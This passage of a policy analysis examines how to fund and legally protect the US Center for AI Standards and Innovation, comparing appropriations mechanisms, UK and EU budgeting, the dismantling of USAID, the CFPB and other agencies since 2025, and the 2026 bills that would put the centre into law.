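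**Conditions on spending.** Congress can fund an agency but forbid certain uses of the money. In 1996 it barred the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention from using injury-prevention funds to "advocate or promote gun control". It also redirected $2.6 million, the amount the agency had been spending on firearms research. The agency largely avoided such research for more than two decades, although the wording did not ban it. A similar condition in a spending law could stop CAISI from publishing evaluations of American models, even if a statute listed publication among its functions.

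**Stopgap budgets.** When Congress hasn't passed its spending bills by the start of the fiscal year, it usually passes a continuing resolution, which keeps agencies funded at roughly the previous year's rate and normally rules out new projects. This protects a small body from sudden cuts but also stops it from growing.

If stopgap funding expires with nothing to replace it, most staff whose work does not protect life or property must stop working. The shutdown of autumn 2025 lasted 43 days. Even if a statute named their office, an evaluator halfway through testing an unreleased model would have to stop, while the developer could release the model on schedule.

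### When the president withholds money

The executive can also decline to spend money that Congress has provided, which is called impoundment. After Richard Nixon withheld billions of dollars from programmes he opposed, Congress passed the Impoundment Control Act of 1974. Under the act, a president can delay spending for limited reasons, such as preparing for emergencies, but not because he dislikes the programme. To cancel the spending, he must ask Congress for a rescission. He can withhold the money for 45 days while Congress is in session, and must then release it unless Congress has agreed to cancel it.

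The act lets the Senate pass rescission bills by a simple majority instead of the usual 60 votes. In July 2025 Congress used this procedure to cancel about $9 billion at Trump's request. The cuts included $1.1 billion for the Corporation for Public Broadcasting, which supported local radio and television stations under a 1967 law. In January 2026 the corporation's board voted to dissolve it. As with OTA, Congress had taken away the money without repealing the statute.

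In August 2025 Trump tried a more contested method, the pocket rescission. He asked Congress to cancel $4.9 billion in foreign aid so close to the end of the fiscal year that much of the money would expire before the 45 days were up. GAO considers this illegal because it lets a president cancel money without Congress's consent. In September the Supreme Court let the administration keep withholding about $4 billion while a lawsuit continued. The majority thought the 1974 act probably prevented the aid organisations from suing in the way they had.

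If outsiders cannot sue, enforcement depends mostly on GAO, whose head can sue to have money released. In the act's first fifty years GAO brought only one such case, which ended without a judgment. GAO can also publish findings, but a finding does not release the money. In August 2025, for example, it found that the administration had unlawfully withheld medical research funds.

The dispute continued into 2026. The Stand Up for Science Foundation's *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills* describes growing concern in Congress about science agencies that delayed, redirected or failed to spend their funds. The foundation campaigns for research spending, but the Senate's draft budgets support its account because they add requirements for agencies to report on their spending plans.

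The executive branch can delay funding without a formal request to Congress. According to NIST, the Commerce Department and the president's budget office review the agency's spending plan after the budget becomes law, and NIST receives the money only after Congress then approves the plan. A slow review could leave CAISI unable to hire for months.

A hostile administration might not need any of these methods against CAISI. NIST can spend less on CAISI than the ceiling allows without impounding funds, as long as it spends the rest of its research money on something else.

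### CAISI's budget, year by year

The institute did not yet exist when Biden sent Congress his budget proposals for fiscal 2024, so it had no budget request and started with money from the rest of NIST. Congress cut NIST's research budget from $890 million to $857 million that year, and *NIST Budget Update* (Szakal, 2024) listed up to $10 million of the $857 million for reprogramming to the institute. The cuts led to a hiring freeze and the loss of students and junior researchers who had been working on standards for electric vehicles and other fields, according to Axios' *House GOP budget proposals fall short for tech agencies* (2024). NIST's director warned that the agency would struggle without additional money for the institute.

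Biden asked for much more for fiscal 2025, including $50 million for the institute, according to the Center for AI Policy's *Statement on President's FY25 Budget Request* (2024). But Congress never passed a normal budget for that year, so the proposed expansion failed without a separate vote. Instead, a stopgap signed in March 2025 extended the 2024 funding arrangements until the end of September, as Public Knowledge (2025) explained in a letter to appropriators.

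| Fiscal year | President's request | What Congress provided |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | None | Up to $10 million, from NIST's existing research budget |
| 2025 | $50 million | 2024 arrangements extended for the full year |
| 2026 | A $150 million cut to NIST's research and standards work as a whole | Up to $10 million for CAISI |
| 2027 | $27 million or $28 million | No full-year budget by 5 December 2026 |

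CAISI's spending is harder to establish, because NIST's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission* combines the centre with other AI work in its main tables. The submission does show that, for NIST's research account as a whole, the money provided can differ widely from the money used. NIST ended fiscal 2025 with $81 million in that account that it had not yet committed.

CAISI has also had money from outside NIST's budget. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, counts a $10 million loan, spread over fiscal 2025 and 2026, from the Technology Modernization Fund, which helps agencies improve their computer systems. Including half of that loan, the centre had about $15 million for 2026. The loan was mainly for building tools to evaluate models and help agencies use AI safely, a narrower purpose than CAISI's full range of work.

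For fiscal 2027 the Trump administration asked Congress to more than double CAISI's budget. *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) puts the increase at $17 million, from $11 million to $28 million. *Unleashing the Golden Age of Science* (House Science Committee, 2026) gives a total of $27 million. The difference is probably due to about $0.9 million in routine adjustments, which the committee lists separately from the $16.1 million for expanding CAISI. The request includes 34 new posts for AI work, and most of the new money would pay for evaluating American and foreign systems.

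The same request would cut NIST's total budget by 54% and end federal funding for the Manufacturing Extension Partnership, a network of centres that advises small manufacturers. Congress established that programme in a 1988 act and gave it $175 million for 2026. The administration thus proposed to close a statutory programme while expanding a centre that has no statute. Despite its statute, the programme needed its supporters in Congress to protect its money, and the House committee's bill kept the full $175 million.

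The two houses disagree about NIST's budget for 2027. The House Appropriations Committee (2026) sent its bill to the full House on 15 May. It provides $725 million for NIST's own research, $119 million less than in 2026, according to House Appropriations Committee Democrats. *Senate Science Funding Proposals Revealed* (McKenzie, 2026) reports that Senate appropriators published their draft on 12 November. The draft would give NIST $1.1 billion in total, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027*. These totals do not determine CAISI's share, which could grow even if NIST's research budget is cut, but other laboratories would have to pay for the increase, as they did in 2024.

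On 5 December 2026 the government was still running on a stopgap due to expire on 11 December. Congress could pass a full budget, extend the stopgap or let agencies shut down. Another stopgap would probably postpone CAISI's expansion again.

### Does CAISI need $100 million a year?

Obernolte has said that CAISI probably needs close to $100 million a year, according to FedScoop's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation*. In June he proposed an amendment to write that figure into his bill, then withdrew it and acknowledged that nobody could yet know the exact cost, Roll Call reported.

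IFP reached a similar figure by pricing the tasks that the administration's AI Action Plan and Howard Lutnick's 2025 announcement gave CAISI. It estimated that doing all of them would cost $84 million a year. About $52 million would pay for four areas of work, the largest being the development of evaluations and standards, at $24.6 million. The rest would cover support staff, computing, contracts and overheads. A more limited CAISI would cost $26 million, close to the administration's request, and could run basic tests but would have little capacity to work with industry or other countries.

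The estimate depends heavily on staffing. IFP assumed that each technical specialist would cost about $350,000 a year, including overheads, and set computing at only 8% of the combined cost of staff and overheads. Testing AI agents on long tasks could require more computing, but security agencies could develop some of the tests, which would reduce CAISI's costs. The figures support an annual budget in the tens of millions better than any exact sum.

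IFP also calculated that the United States would spend $850 million a year on CAISI if it devoted the same share of government spending to it as Britain does to its counterpart. This figure is a poor guide to what CAISI needs, because testing a model costs about the same in a large country as in a small one.

### Britain and the EU

In the UK, the Treasury sets each department's budget limits for several years at a time in a spending review. The June 2025 review set day-to-day budgets up to 2028–29 and investment budgets up to 2029–30. Each year the government asks the House of Commons to approve Estimates, which set out how much money each department needs and broadly what for. MPs can reduce an Estimate but cannot increase it, and they almost never change one. The last request they rejected was for a second bathroom for the Lord Chancellor, in 1919.

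A vote in Parliament therefore poses little risk to AISI's funding. The main risk is a decision inside government. The government announced £100 million for AISI's predecessor, the taskforce, in April 2023, and the Associated Press comparison with CAISI implies that AISI now has about $80 million a year, or roughly £60 million. The Cabinet Office could move money from AISI to cover an overspend on another programme, or the Treasury could reopen the department's spending limits. When ministers move a body between departments, as they did with AISI in July 2026, the two departments also have to agree how much money goes with it.

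The EU's multiannual financial framework sets spending limits for seven years, and needs the agreement of every member state and the consent of the European Parliament. The Parliament and the Council then agree a budget for each year within those limits. If they miss the deadline, the EU can generally spend up to one-twelfth of the previous year's budget each month, so its offices stay open.

Unlike a separate EU agency, the AI Office has no budget of its own. The Commission pays the Office's officials from its general staff budget, and much of the Office's project money comes from the Digital Europe Programme, which funds EU work on technology. The Office's staff of more than 140 is therefore a better guide to its resources than any single budget figure. The EU's current long-term budget ends in December 2027, so the Office's funding after that depends on the next one. The Office could cite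 the AI Act's requirement for "adequate resources" when that budget is negotiated.

A multi-year plan makes it easier for managers to hire specialists and sign computing contracts. Neither the British nor the EU plan ensures that the AI safety body receives its share, because the limits apply to much larger areas of spending. But both systems remove the risk that an unrelated dispute, such as one over health insurance or border policy, will close the body for six weeks.

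### The same cut with and without legal duties

Two hypothetical testing institutes each have an annual budget of $40 million. The first has no legal duties. The second must assess every advanced model within 60 days of a developer's notice and investigate serious accidents, which costs it $16 million a year. Each government then halves its institute's budget.

| | No legal duties | Legal duties |
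|---|---|---|
| Budget before the cut | $40 million | $40 million |
| Budget after the cut | $20 million | $20 million |
| Cost of legal duties | None | $16 million |
| Free for other work before the cut | $40 million | $24 million |
| Free for other work after the cut | $20 million | $4 million |

The director of the first institute can choose what to save. She might keep all the tests for biological weapons and drop the conferences, or the minister might tell her to do the opposite. At the second institute, the assessments and investigations continue, but money for all other work falls by 83%. The other work includes research into new testing methods, so within a few years the institute could be meeting its deadlines with outdated tests.

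The second institute's duties help it argue against a cut. Its director can tell the finance ministry how many assessments the law requires and what they cost, and warn that a deeper cut would make the government break the law. If the government still cut the budget to $10 million, the institute would miss deadlines. A developer waiting for an assessment might get a court to order one, but the court could not fund it.

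A statute best protects a task from cuts when the duty is specific enough that its cost can be estimated. A general duty to study AI risks would cost whatever the government chose to spend.

### Safer money and democratic control

Congress could make CAISI's funding safer while keeping it in the annual budget. The Senate Appropriations Committee's draft bill (2026) uses three methods for another Commerce agency, the International Trade Administration. Of the agency's $590 million, $102 million would remain available until September 2028, $12 million would come from fees, and at least $16.4 million would have to go to enforcing trade duties against China.

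A spending minimum like this would protect CAISI more than its present ceiling does, especially if it were written into the act itself, where it would bind NIST. But it would also make NIST keep spending on the centre even if the centre's work became poor or another laboratory could do it better.

Money that can be spent over several years would let the centre sign longer contracts and keep working through a short shutdown, as long as some of it remained. But Congress could still cancel it. Congress normally funded the Corporation for Public Broadcasting two years in advance to shield broadcasters from political pressure, then cancelled both years' funding at once.

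Fees move the cost of supervision from taxpayers to AI companies. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, the Commission charges very large online platforms a yearly fee of up to 0.05% of their worldwide net income to cover the cost of supervising them. The AI Act has no equivalent yearly fee for makers of general-purpose models. Companies can also challenge fees in court. In September 2025 the EU's General Court annulled the fees for Meta and TikTok because the Commission had set its method of calculation in the wrong kind of legal act. The court left the fees in force temporarily while the Commission corrected the error.

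Fees would be harder for a voluntary testing body to collect and riskier for it to rely on. Only a few companies build the most advanced models, so losing one customer could cost CAISI a large part of its income, and its managers would have a reason to avoid upsetting that customer. A compulsory levy would reduce this risk because a company could not withdraw its money after a bad result, but the levy would need legislation.

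IFP suggests other sources of funding, including a NIST foundation that could accept money from industry and charities. It adds that other agencies could pay CAISI for evaluations. Donations carry much the same risk as voluntary fees. Payments from agencies carry less of that risk, but they would steer the centre towards testing whatever its government customers wanted.

The strongest protection is income from outside annual appropriations, like the Federal Reserve money that funds the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. This protection is also the hardest to reconcile with democratic control. The yearly budget gives elected representatives a regular chance to question a body's leaders and stop paying for work they think is harmful or useless. A body with permanent income can ignore much of that pressure, whether it comes from a politician protecting a favoured company or from one who has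 found a serious mistake.

The case for giving up some control over funding is stronger for a regulator that has to fine powerful companies than for a research centre that relies on voluntary agreements. For CAISI, a minimum sum in the budget act and money that can be spent over two or three years would remove much of the uncertainty, and Congress could still change its mind.

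## What a statute has not prevented: US agencies since 2025

The case for statute also assumes that only another law can undo what a law created. Since January 2025 the Trump administration has closed, emptied or taken control of several agencies without Congress first repealing the laws that established them. USAID, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau and the US Institute of Peace had different legal protections and fared differently.

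### USAID

The US Agency for International Development (USAID) ran most American foreign aid. Like CAISI, it began without a statute of its own. John F. Kennedy set it up by executive order in 1961, and Congress wrote it into law only in 1998. The 1998 act gave Bill Clinton 60 days to submit a reorganisation plan that could have abolished the agency. Clinton kept it, so the act then provided that USAID existed within the executive branch.

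The act gave the agency a fairly bare basis in law. It set no minimum staff and did not protect the agency's head from dismissal. Most of the powers to provide aid belonged to the president, who could delegate them to USAID or to the State Department. Budget laws also required the administration to consult Congress before reorganising the agency.

On his first day back in office, Trump ordered a 90-day pause in foreign development aid. Within two weeks officials had shut USAID staff out of their headquarters, and Secretary of State Marco Rubio had become the agency's acting head. Rubio announced on 10 March 2025 that he was cancelling 83% of its programmes. On 1 July USAID stopped providing aid, and the State Department took over the remaining programmes. USAID, which had employed more than 10,000 people, kept only a small team to close its accounts.

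Several judges intervened, but none stopped the closure for long. One briefly blocked the agency from putting about 2,200 employees on leave, then allowed the plan to proceed. Another found in March that Elon Musk and his cost-cutting team, the Department of Government Efficiency, had probably violated the Constitution by dismantling an agency that Congress had created. An appeals court suspended that ruling ten days later, partly because it thought properly appointed officials had approved the main decisions. The 1998 act did not protect USAID's staff, programmes or separate place in government.

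### The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau

Congress created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) in 2010, after the financial crisis, to protect people who use banks, loans and credit cards. Its statute is much more detailed than USAID's. It lists offices the bureau must have, and requires a telephone line, a website and a database for complaints.

In February 2025 Trump dismissed the bureau's director and soon put his budget chief, Russell Vought, in charge. Vought told staff to stop nearly all work and closed the headquarters. A staff union and other plaintiffs sued. In March Judge Amy Berman Jackson issued a preliminary injunction, an order that protects the plaintiffs until the court decides the case. The injunction barred mass layoffs and other steps that would substantially impair the bureau's statutory work, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB and NTEU jointly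 seek and obtain stay of litigation* (2026).

The bureau's funding comes from outside the annual budget, but it depends on the director requesting it. The Federal Reserve pays what the director requests, up to a limit, and Vought did not want to request any. Jackson ruled that he had to request enough to carry out the bureau's legal functions. He then received $145 million for the first quarter of 2026 and requested $75.8 million for the second (Bloomberg Government, *Vought's Latest CFPB Plan Sent to Judge Who Halted Mass Firings*). In September 2026 another judge found the attempt to halt the funding unlawful and unconstitutional, after two others had made similar rulings (Berry 2026, *Another judge rejects Trump's attempt to halt CFPB funding*).

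The administration had first tried to cut up to 90% of the staff (Reuters, *US appeals court blocks Trump admin from enacting new plans*, 2026). In March 2026 it proposed a smaller cut, from 1,174 employees to 556 (Orrick, *En banc D.C. Circuit denies CFPB motion to modify stay*, 2026). In June the full federal appeals court in Washington refused to allow immediate layoffs and sent the new plan back to Jackson (D.C. Circuit, *National Treasury Employees Union v. Vought*, 2026).

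Both sides then asked Jackson to wait for a permanent director. She agreed to a pause until 60 days after the Senate confirms Trump's nominee, Brian Johnson, or 3 January 2027, whichever comes first (Orrick, *District court grants partial stay of CFPB reduction-in-force litigation*, 2026). The injunction and current staffing levels remain in place during the pause (National Law Review, *Court Pauses Litigation Over CFPB Workforce Reduction Plan*, 2026). A Senate committee approved Johnson's nomination 13 to 11 in September (Reuters, *US Senate panel votes to advance Trump pick for consumer watchdog*, 2026).

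The bureau still exists and has kept many of its staff, but it does far less. In December 2025 its employees were still being paid but had very little to do, according to PYMNTS's *CFPB Workers in Limbo Following New White House Cutbacks*, which cited the Wall Street Journal. Six months later, the Associated Press's *Trump names former CFPB official Brian Johnson* (2026) described the bureau as largely inoperable since Trump's return and said much of its recent activity was aimed at undoing its earlier work.

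### The US Institute of Peace

Congress founded the US Institute of Peace in 1984 to do research, train people in peacemaking and help resolve conflicts abroad. Judge Beryl Howell of the US District Court for the District of Columbia explained in *United States Institute of Peace v. Jackson* (2025) that Congress wanted the institute to do this without formally involving the US government in foreign disputes. The institute is an independent nonprofit corporation. Under its statute, the president can remove board members only on limited grounds, such as a felony conviction or persistent neglect of duty, or when the board or certain committees of Congress recommend it.

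Of the three, the institute is most like an AI safety body because it is small, does research and cannot give orders to companies. Its leaders also had the strongest protection.

In February 2025 Trump ordered the elimination of the US Institute of Peace "to the maximum extent consistent with applicable law", as quoted in the America First Policy Institute's defence of the administration, *U.S. Institute of Peace v. Kenneth Jackson* (2025). In March he dismissed most of the board. The three members who held seats through their government posts, including the secretaries of state and defence, installed a new president of the institute. Musk's team entered the building with police help, and the new leaders dismissed nearly all the staff.

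In May Howell ruled that the dismissals had violated the institute's statute and called Trump's actions a "gross usurpation of power", according to JURIST's *US federal judge rules Trump lacks authority* (2025). The old leaders regained control for about five weeks. The D.C. Circuit's *United States Institute of Peace v. Jackson* (2025) suspended Howell's ruling on 27 June because the three judges thought the government was likely to win its appeal. The new leaders returned and dismissed most of the staff again.

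In *United States Institute of Peace v. Jackson*, the appeals court refused to lift part of the suspension in November 2025 and put the case on hold until the Supreme Court ruled on a similar dispute, *Trump v. Slaughter* (Alpert, Vayda and Canady, 2025). The Supreme Court's decision in June 2026 weakened the old board's case.

### How small an agency can lawfully become

A president may generally shrink an agency as long as it can still do what its statute requires. The dispute is over how much staff and money that takes and who decides.

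In April 2025 the appeals court briefly let the CFPB dismiss employees it had individually assessed and found unnecessary to its legal duties. Within a week the bureau sent layoff notices to nearly 1,500 of its roughly 1,700 employees. Judge Jackson doubted that anyone had seriously assessed them and stopped the layoffs, and the appeals court then withdrew its permission. Her task was easier because the bureau's duties were specific. A judge can much more easily check whether anybody answers a complaints line than whether NIST is doing enough to "advance" AI guidelines.

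The administration has a reasonable financial argument for shrinking the CFPB's workforce. In 2025 Congress cut the limit on what the bureau can draw from the Federal Reserve by nearly half. The bureau's deputy director, Geoffrey Gradler, wrote that without a smaller workforce it would be "mathematically impossible to comply with the law", according to Banking Dive. If salaries used up the budget, the bureau could not pay for other things the law requires. But after telling the court that the bureau might run short of money as early as October 2026, the administration agreed to a delay that could last until January 2027. This makes the shortage look less urgent than Gradler suggested.

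### Who may sue

An American court will hear a case only if the plaintiff has standing. The plaintiff must have suffered, or be about to suffer, a concrete injury caused by the defendant that a court can remedy. Disliking an agency's closure is not enough, and individual members of Congress can rarely sue just because a president has ignored a law they voted for.

Although employees who lose their jobs have an obvious injury, Congress has sent most disputes about federal employment to special bodies such as the Merit Systems Protection Board. These bodies can order an agency to take back someone it wrongly dismissed, but they are poorly suited to deciding whether a president may dismantle the agency.

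People who use an agency's services can sometimes sue over cuts to it. The plaintiffs in the CFPB case included a terminally ill pastor who had been expecting the bureau's help with her student loans. A three-judge appeals panel ruled for the government in August 2025, finding that the court lacked jurisdiction over some claims and that the others had no valid legal basis, according to Law & Crime. The full appeals court set that judgment aside in December and kept the interim limits on layoffs (Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *D.C. Circuit grants rehearing en banc in NTEU v. CFPB* (2025)).

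American Banker's *Appeals court agrees to rehear CFPB union's case* explains that one issue in the case is whether anyone can challenge a decision to close an agency if officials never set it out in a formal document. Plaintiffs usually have to identify a specific final decision. If the government wins on this point, an administration could close an agency through a series of emails and cancelled contracts, and its opponents would have to contest each one separately.

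### What emergency rulings settle

Two Supreme Court orders in July 2025 made large staff cuts easier. In one of them, Trump v. AFGE, unions, nonprofit groups and local governments had challenged an executive order that told agencies to plan large layoffs. A California judge had blocked the plans at about 20 agencies, including the Commerce Department. On 8 July the Supreme Court lifted the block. It said the executive order was probably lawful, but expressed no view on whether any agency's plan was.

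The second case, McMahon v. New York, concerned the Education Department, which Congress established in 1979. The department had dismissed nearly 1,400 people, and a Massachusetts judge had ordered it to take them back. On 14 July the Supreme Court suspended that order without giving reasons. Justice Sonia Sotomayor, dissenting with two colleagues, argued that only Congress could abolish the department and that the layoffs would leave it unable to carry out its legal duties.

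Neither order was a final judgment. An emergency ruling formally decides only what may happen while a lawsuit continues, and the plaintiffs can still win. But in the meantime dismissed staff find other jobs, and partner organisations close or turn to other work. There may be little left to restore by the time a court decides the case, as with the executive orders that had already moved staff or property.

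An emergency order can also keep an agency running for years without settling whether the plaintiffs are right. The CFPB kept most of its remaining staff through 2026 because of a preliminary injunction from March 2025.

### The power to remove an agency's leaders

The Supreme Court did reach a final decision on the removal of agency leaders. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer law, has five commissioners with seven-year terms. Its statute allowed the president to remove them only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". In March 2025 Trump dismissed Rebecca Slaughter and another Democratic commissioner because their service did not fit his priorities.

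Slaughter won in the lower courts, which relied on *Humphrey's Executor*, a 1935 decision that had upheld the same protection. In September the Supreme Court suspended the order reinstating her. On 29 June 2026, it overruled *Humphrey's Executor* and struck down the protection by six votes to three in *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026). Chief Justice John Roberts reasoned that the Constitution gives all executive power to the president, who must therefore be able to dismiss the people who use it on his behalf.

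Sotomayor objected in dissent that the Constitution does not mention the removal of officials, that the country's founders disagreed about it, and that the decision upset more than a century of practice. Justice Neil Gorsuch, who agreed with the result, pointed out that Congress might never have given these agencies so much power without protections against removal, but a president could now veto a bill to take that power back.

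The decision does not cover every official. On the same day, in Trump v. Cook, the Court upheld protections for governors of the Federal Reserve because of the institution's distinct history. Mayer Brown (2026) notes that the Court also declined to define the limits of executive power and left the position of certain specialised courts undecided. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) adds that the Court did not explicitly address "inferior officers", who work under a more senior official such as a cabinet secretary.

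A president can also partly avoid a statutory requirement that the Senate approve an appointment. In November 2025 Trump nominated Stuart Levenbach, who had no background in consumer protection, to lead the CFPB. Many observers saw the nomination as a technical step to extend Vought's time as acting director. The Senate returned it without a vote in January 2026, which allowed Vought to stay until August, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *Senate sends Levenbach nomination to be CFPB Director back to President* (2026).

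### What the statutes did achieve

18F, a team of software engineers and designers that helped other agencies build websites and online services, shows what can happen without a statute. The General Services Administration, which manages federal buildings and purchasing, set it up in 2014 by its own decision. 18F's legal position was almost the same as CAISI's, since only the host agency had a statute.

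On 1 March 2025, the General Services Administration (GSA) emailed about 90 employees to say it was eliminating their unit, 18F. They lost access to their computers the same day. They could challenge their treatment as employees, but they could not argue that the law required GSA to keep 18F.

| Body | Existence | Task | Money and staff | Powers | Place in government |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| USAID | Ended in practice in July 2025 | State Department runs the remaining programmes | Most programmes cancelled, nearly all staff gone | Used by the State Department | Lost |
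| CFPB | Kept | Mostly idle | Many staff kept by court order; funding limit nearly halved | Kept in law, little used | Kept |
| US Institute of Peace | Kept in law | Mostly stopped | Nearly all staff dismissed | None over companies | Under the president's control |
| 18F | Ended | Partly continued by other teams | All staff dismissed | None | Lost |

The CFPB's statute gave the plaintiffs specific duties to rely on in court, which gave the bureau time for circumstances to change. By the summer of 2026 the administration had moved from trying to cut 90% of the staff to letting a new director reconsider a cut of about half. When senators asked Johnson about eliminating the bureau, he said he did not intend to and that "The CFPB is a creature of statute", according to LexBlog's *CFPB director nominee Brian Johnson won't endorse eliminating the CFPB* (2026). Johnson had reason to reassure senators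 whose votes he needed, but the statute also gave him a simple answer to presidential advisers who wanted to eliminate the bureau.

The statutes also make restoration easier. A future president could revive the CFPB by appointing a willing director, requesting money from the Federal Reserve and hiring under the existing law. Reviving the Institute of Peace would require money from Congress but no new founding act. However, the same president could recreate 18F just as quickly, because its host already had the authority. This advantage of a statute is therefore small for a voluntary research unit, but it matters much more for a regulator, whose powers only a legislature can grant.

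The second premise therefore holds in a narrow sense. The administration could not repeal the founding laws by itself, but it could dismantle most of what they had created. Specific duties that someone could enforce in court slowed it far more than a clause stating that an agency exists.

### A small institute with an appointed director

CAISI currently has none of these protections. If Congress passed a law that only named it, the centre would be in roughly the same position as USAID after 1998. The Commerce Secretary could not openly abolish it but could leave it with two employees.

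A list of specific duties would bring CAISI closer to the CFPB, but enforcing those duties would still require someone able to sue. Millions of people have bank accounts and loans, whereas CAISI deals mainly with a few AI companies. A company that lost its chance of a government test would have an injury only if the law entitled it to the test, and it might be glad to avoid testing anyway. Members of the public would struggle to show that CAISI's failure to examine a particular model put them at concrete risk. CAISI's employees could sue over their jobs, but the courts might send them to the Merit Systems Protection Board.

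Congress could also try to protect the director from dismissal. A director whom the Commerce Secretary appoints and supervises would probably be an inferior officer, if the post carried enough authority to count as an office. According to the Congressional Research Service, older Supreme Court decisions let Congress restrict the removal of some inferior officers whom department heads appoint, but Slaughter puts those decisions in doubt. It is also unclear whether a president could dismiss such an officer without going through the secretary.

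The Merit Systems Protection Board ruled that two immigration judges were inferior officers whom the president could remove at will (Law360, *Full Fed. Circ. To Hear Immigration Judges' Firing Challenge*). In June 2026 the full Federal Circuit agreed to review the ruling, an unusual step for an appeals court (Wagner (2026), *In rare move, full appeals court agrees to hear case*).

CAISI's lack of power over companies might help justify protecting its director from removal. In Slaughter, the Court held that an agency exercises executive power when it "'executes' a congressional mandate against private parties". CAISI doesn't do this, because it tests models by agreement. But the Institute of Peace made a similar argument and lost at the emergency stage. The appeals judges found that it shapes foreign affairs "through the exercise of soft power", including grants and fellowships abroad, according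 to Bloomberg Law's *Trump Likely to Prevail on Appeal of Institute of Peace Firings*. Judges could find the same of CAISI, which assesses Chinese models and works with foreign institutes. Giving it compulsory powers over developers would make its director's protection even harder to defend.

### How far the lesson applies elsewhere

The rule on removing leaders is specific to the US Constitution. British and EU legislators can still protect the head of a public body from removal, as they have for the Office for Budget Responsibility and ENISA.

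Standing is also less of an obstacle outside the US. In 1994 an English court let a campaign group, the World Development Movement, challenge British aid for a dam in Malaysia, and ruled the spending unlawful. The group only had to show a sufficient interest in the matter. In the EU, the European Parliament or a member state can sue the Commission for failing to act without proving harm to itself.

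Governments in those systems can still remove a body's staff before they repeal its law. In March 2025 Keir Starmer, then the UK's Prime Minister, announced that he would abolish NHS England, the statutory body that ran the health service in England. Ministers accepted that this needed an act of Parliament, but they announced plans to cut about half the staff at the body and its parent department long before Parliament considered one. A British government with a majority can expect to pass the act it needs eventually, so it has less reason than a US president to leave a statutory body legally in place but without staff.

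## Putting the US centre into law: the bills clause by clause

On 5 December 2026 CAISI still had no statute, although members of Congress had been trying to give it one since 2024. The bill that has advanced furthest, the AI Security and Innovation Act, would require the Commerce Secretary to establish the centre and would list its duties. This would give CAISI a firmer basis than USAID had after 1998. But the bill would give the centre no power over companies and would expire after five years.

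### The attempts of 2024

Maria Cantwell and Todd Young first introduced the Future of AI Innovation Act in the Senate in April 2024, and the Senate Commerce Committee approved it that July. In the House, Jay Obernolte's AI Advancement and Reliability Act would have created a centre at NIST under a different name. The House Science Committee approved it in September 2024 in a package of nine AI bills that it sent to the full House, Axios (2024) reported.

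Neither bill became law before that Congress ended on 3 January 2025. Bills that have not passed both chambers by the end of a two-year Congress lapse, and their sponsors have to start again. Timing probably explains much of the failure. The two committees had approved different texts, and Congress had only a few weeks after the November election to agree on one. Republicans had just won the White House and both chambers, and Donald Trump had promised to repeal Biden's AI order. Republicans had little reason to protect an institute set up at Biden's direction before Trump had decided what to do with it.

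Support in committee did not reliably predict which bills would pass. The CREATE AI Act, which would give researchers shared access to computing power and data, cleared committees in both chambers in 2024. In *Ranking Member Lofgren's Opening Statement at Full Committee Markup* (2026), Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House Science Committee, said the bill had been "ready for the finish line last congress". Her committee had to approve it again in June 2026.

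### The 2026 texts compared

Young and Cantwell reintroduced their bill in February 2026. In April two House members, Ted Lieu and Obernolte, introduced the American Leadership in AI Act. In June Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a discussion draft of a much larger bill, the Great American AI Act. Two weeks later Obernolte and Valerie Foushee, another Democrat, introduced the AI Security and Innovation Act, which deals only with the centre.

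The table compares the three texts with the most developed plans for CAISI.

| | Future of AI Innovation Act (S. 3952) | Great American AI Act (draft) | AI Security and Innovation Act (H.R. 9363) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duty to create the centre | "Shall establish" within 90 days | "Shall establish" within 60 days | "Shall establish" within 60 days |
| Host agency | NIST | Not specified within the Commerce Department | NIST |
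| Tasks | 17 functions | 27 duties | 7 duties, plus three committee additions |
| Authorised funding | No sum | $100 million a year, fiscal 2027 to 2029 | $20 million a year, fiscal 2027 to 2032 |
| Income from fees | None | From auditors and large developers | None |
| End date | None for the centre | Three years after enactment | Five years after enactment |
| Role in regulation | No new enforcement power | Licenses auditors and receives compulsory incident reports | None |
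| State AI laws | No pause | Three-year pause on state laws about developing models | No pause |

The U.S. Senate's *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026* (2026) would give the centre the most lasting legal basis. It would add a section to the NIST Act, after section 22A, and set no end date for the centre. But it authorises no money for the centre and does not require anyone to appoint its head. The centre's 17 functions range from protecting AI systems against cyberattacks to listing the occupations that most need AI training. With $10 million a year, it could not do all of these well.

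The Senate bill would also allow only the centre and the company concerned to see material that the company had marked as confidential. CAISI could give other agencies combined results with the names removed, but these would be little use to an official who needed to know which model could help make a nerve agent. The rule might reassure developers, but it would make it harder for CAISI to work with the defence and energy experts in its TRAINS taskforce.

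The U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026) would give CAISI a role in enforcing rules on AI developers. Developers of the largest models would have to report serious safety incidents, such as the theft of a model's weights or a loss of control, within 15 days of discovering them. Private auditors would check whether developers were following the law and managing catastrophic risks adequately. CAISI would license the auditors, read their reports and refer suspected breaches to the Attorney General, who could ask a court for a penalty of up to $1 million for each day a breach continued.

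The draft would also let the centre charge auditors and large developers for the cost of its work. The fees would go into a separate Treasury account, and the director could spend them without waiting for Congress to pass a budget. That would give CAISI some protection from government shutdowns and from lawmakers who want to cut its funding. But the draft says only that the director "may" charge fees, so an administration that wanted a weaker centre could appoint a director who collected none.

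The draft does not place the centre in NIST, so a Commerce Secretary could put it in the Bureau of Industry and Security, which imposed the export controls on Anthropic in June 2026. Developers might then be more careful about what they showed the centre's testers.

### What the committee changed in June

The House Science Committee approved the AI Security and Innovation Act on 25 June by 29 votes to none. Members first replaced the bill's text with the committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026). The table compares this revised version with the U.S. House of Representatives draft of 16 June.

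| Subject | Draft of 16 June | Text the committee adopted |
|---|---|---|
| Publishing standards and guidelines | The director must publish them | No duty to publish |
| Checks before publication | Consult AI developers on standards and guidelines | Follow NIST's internal review where practicable |
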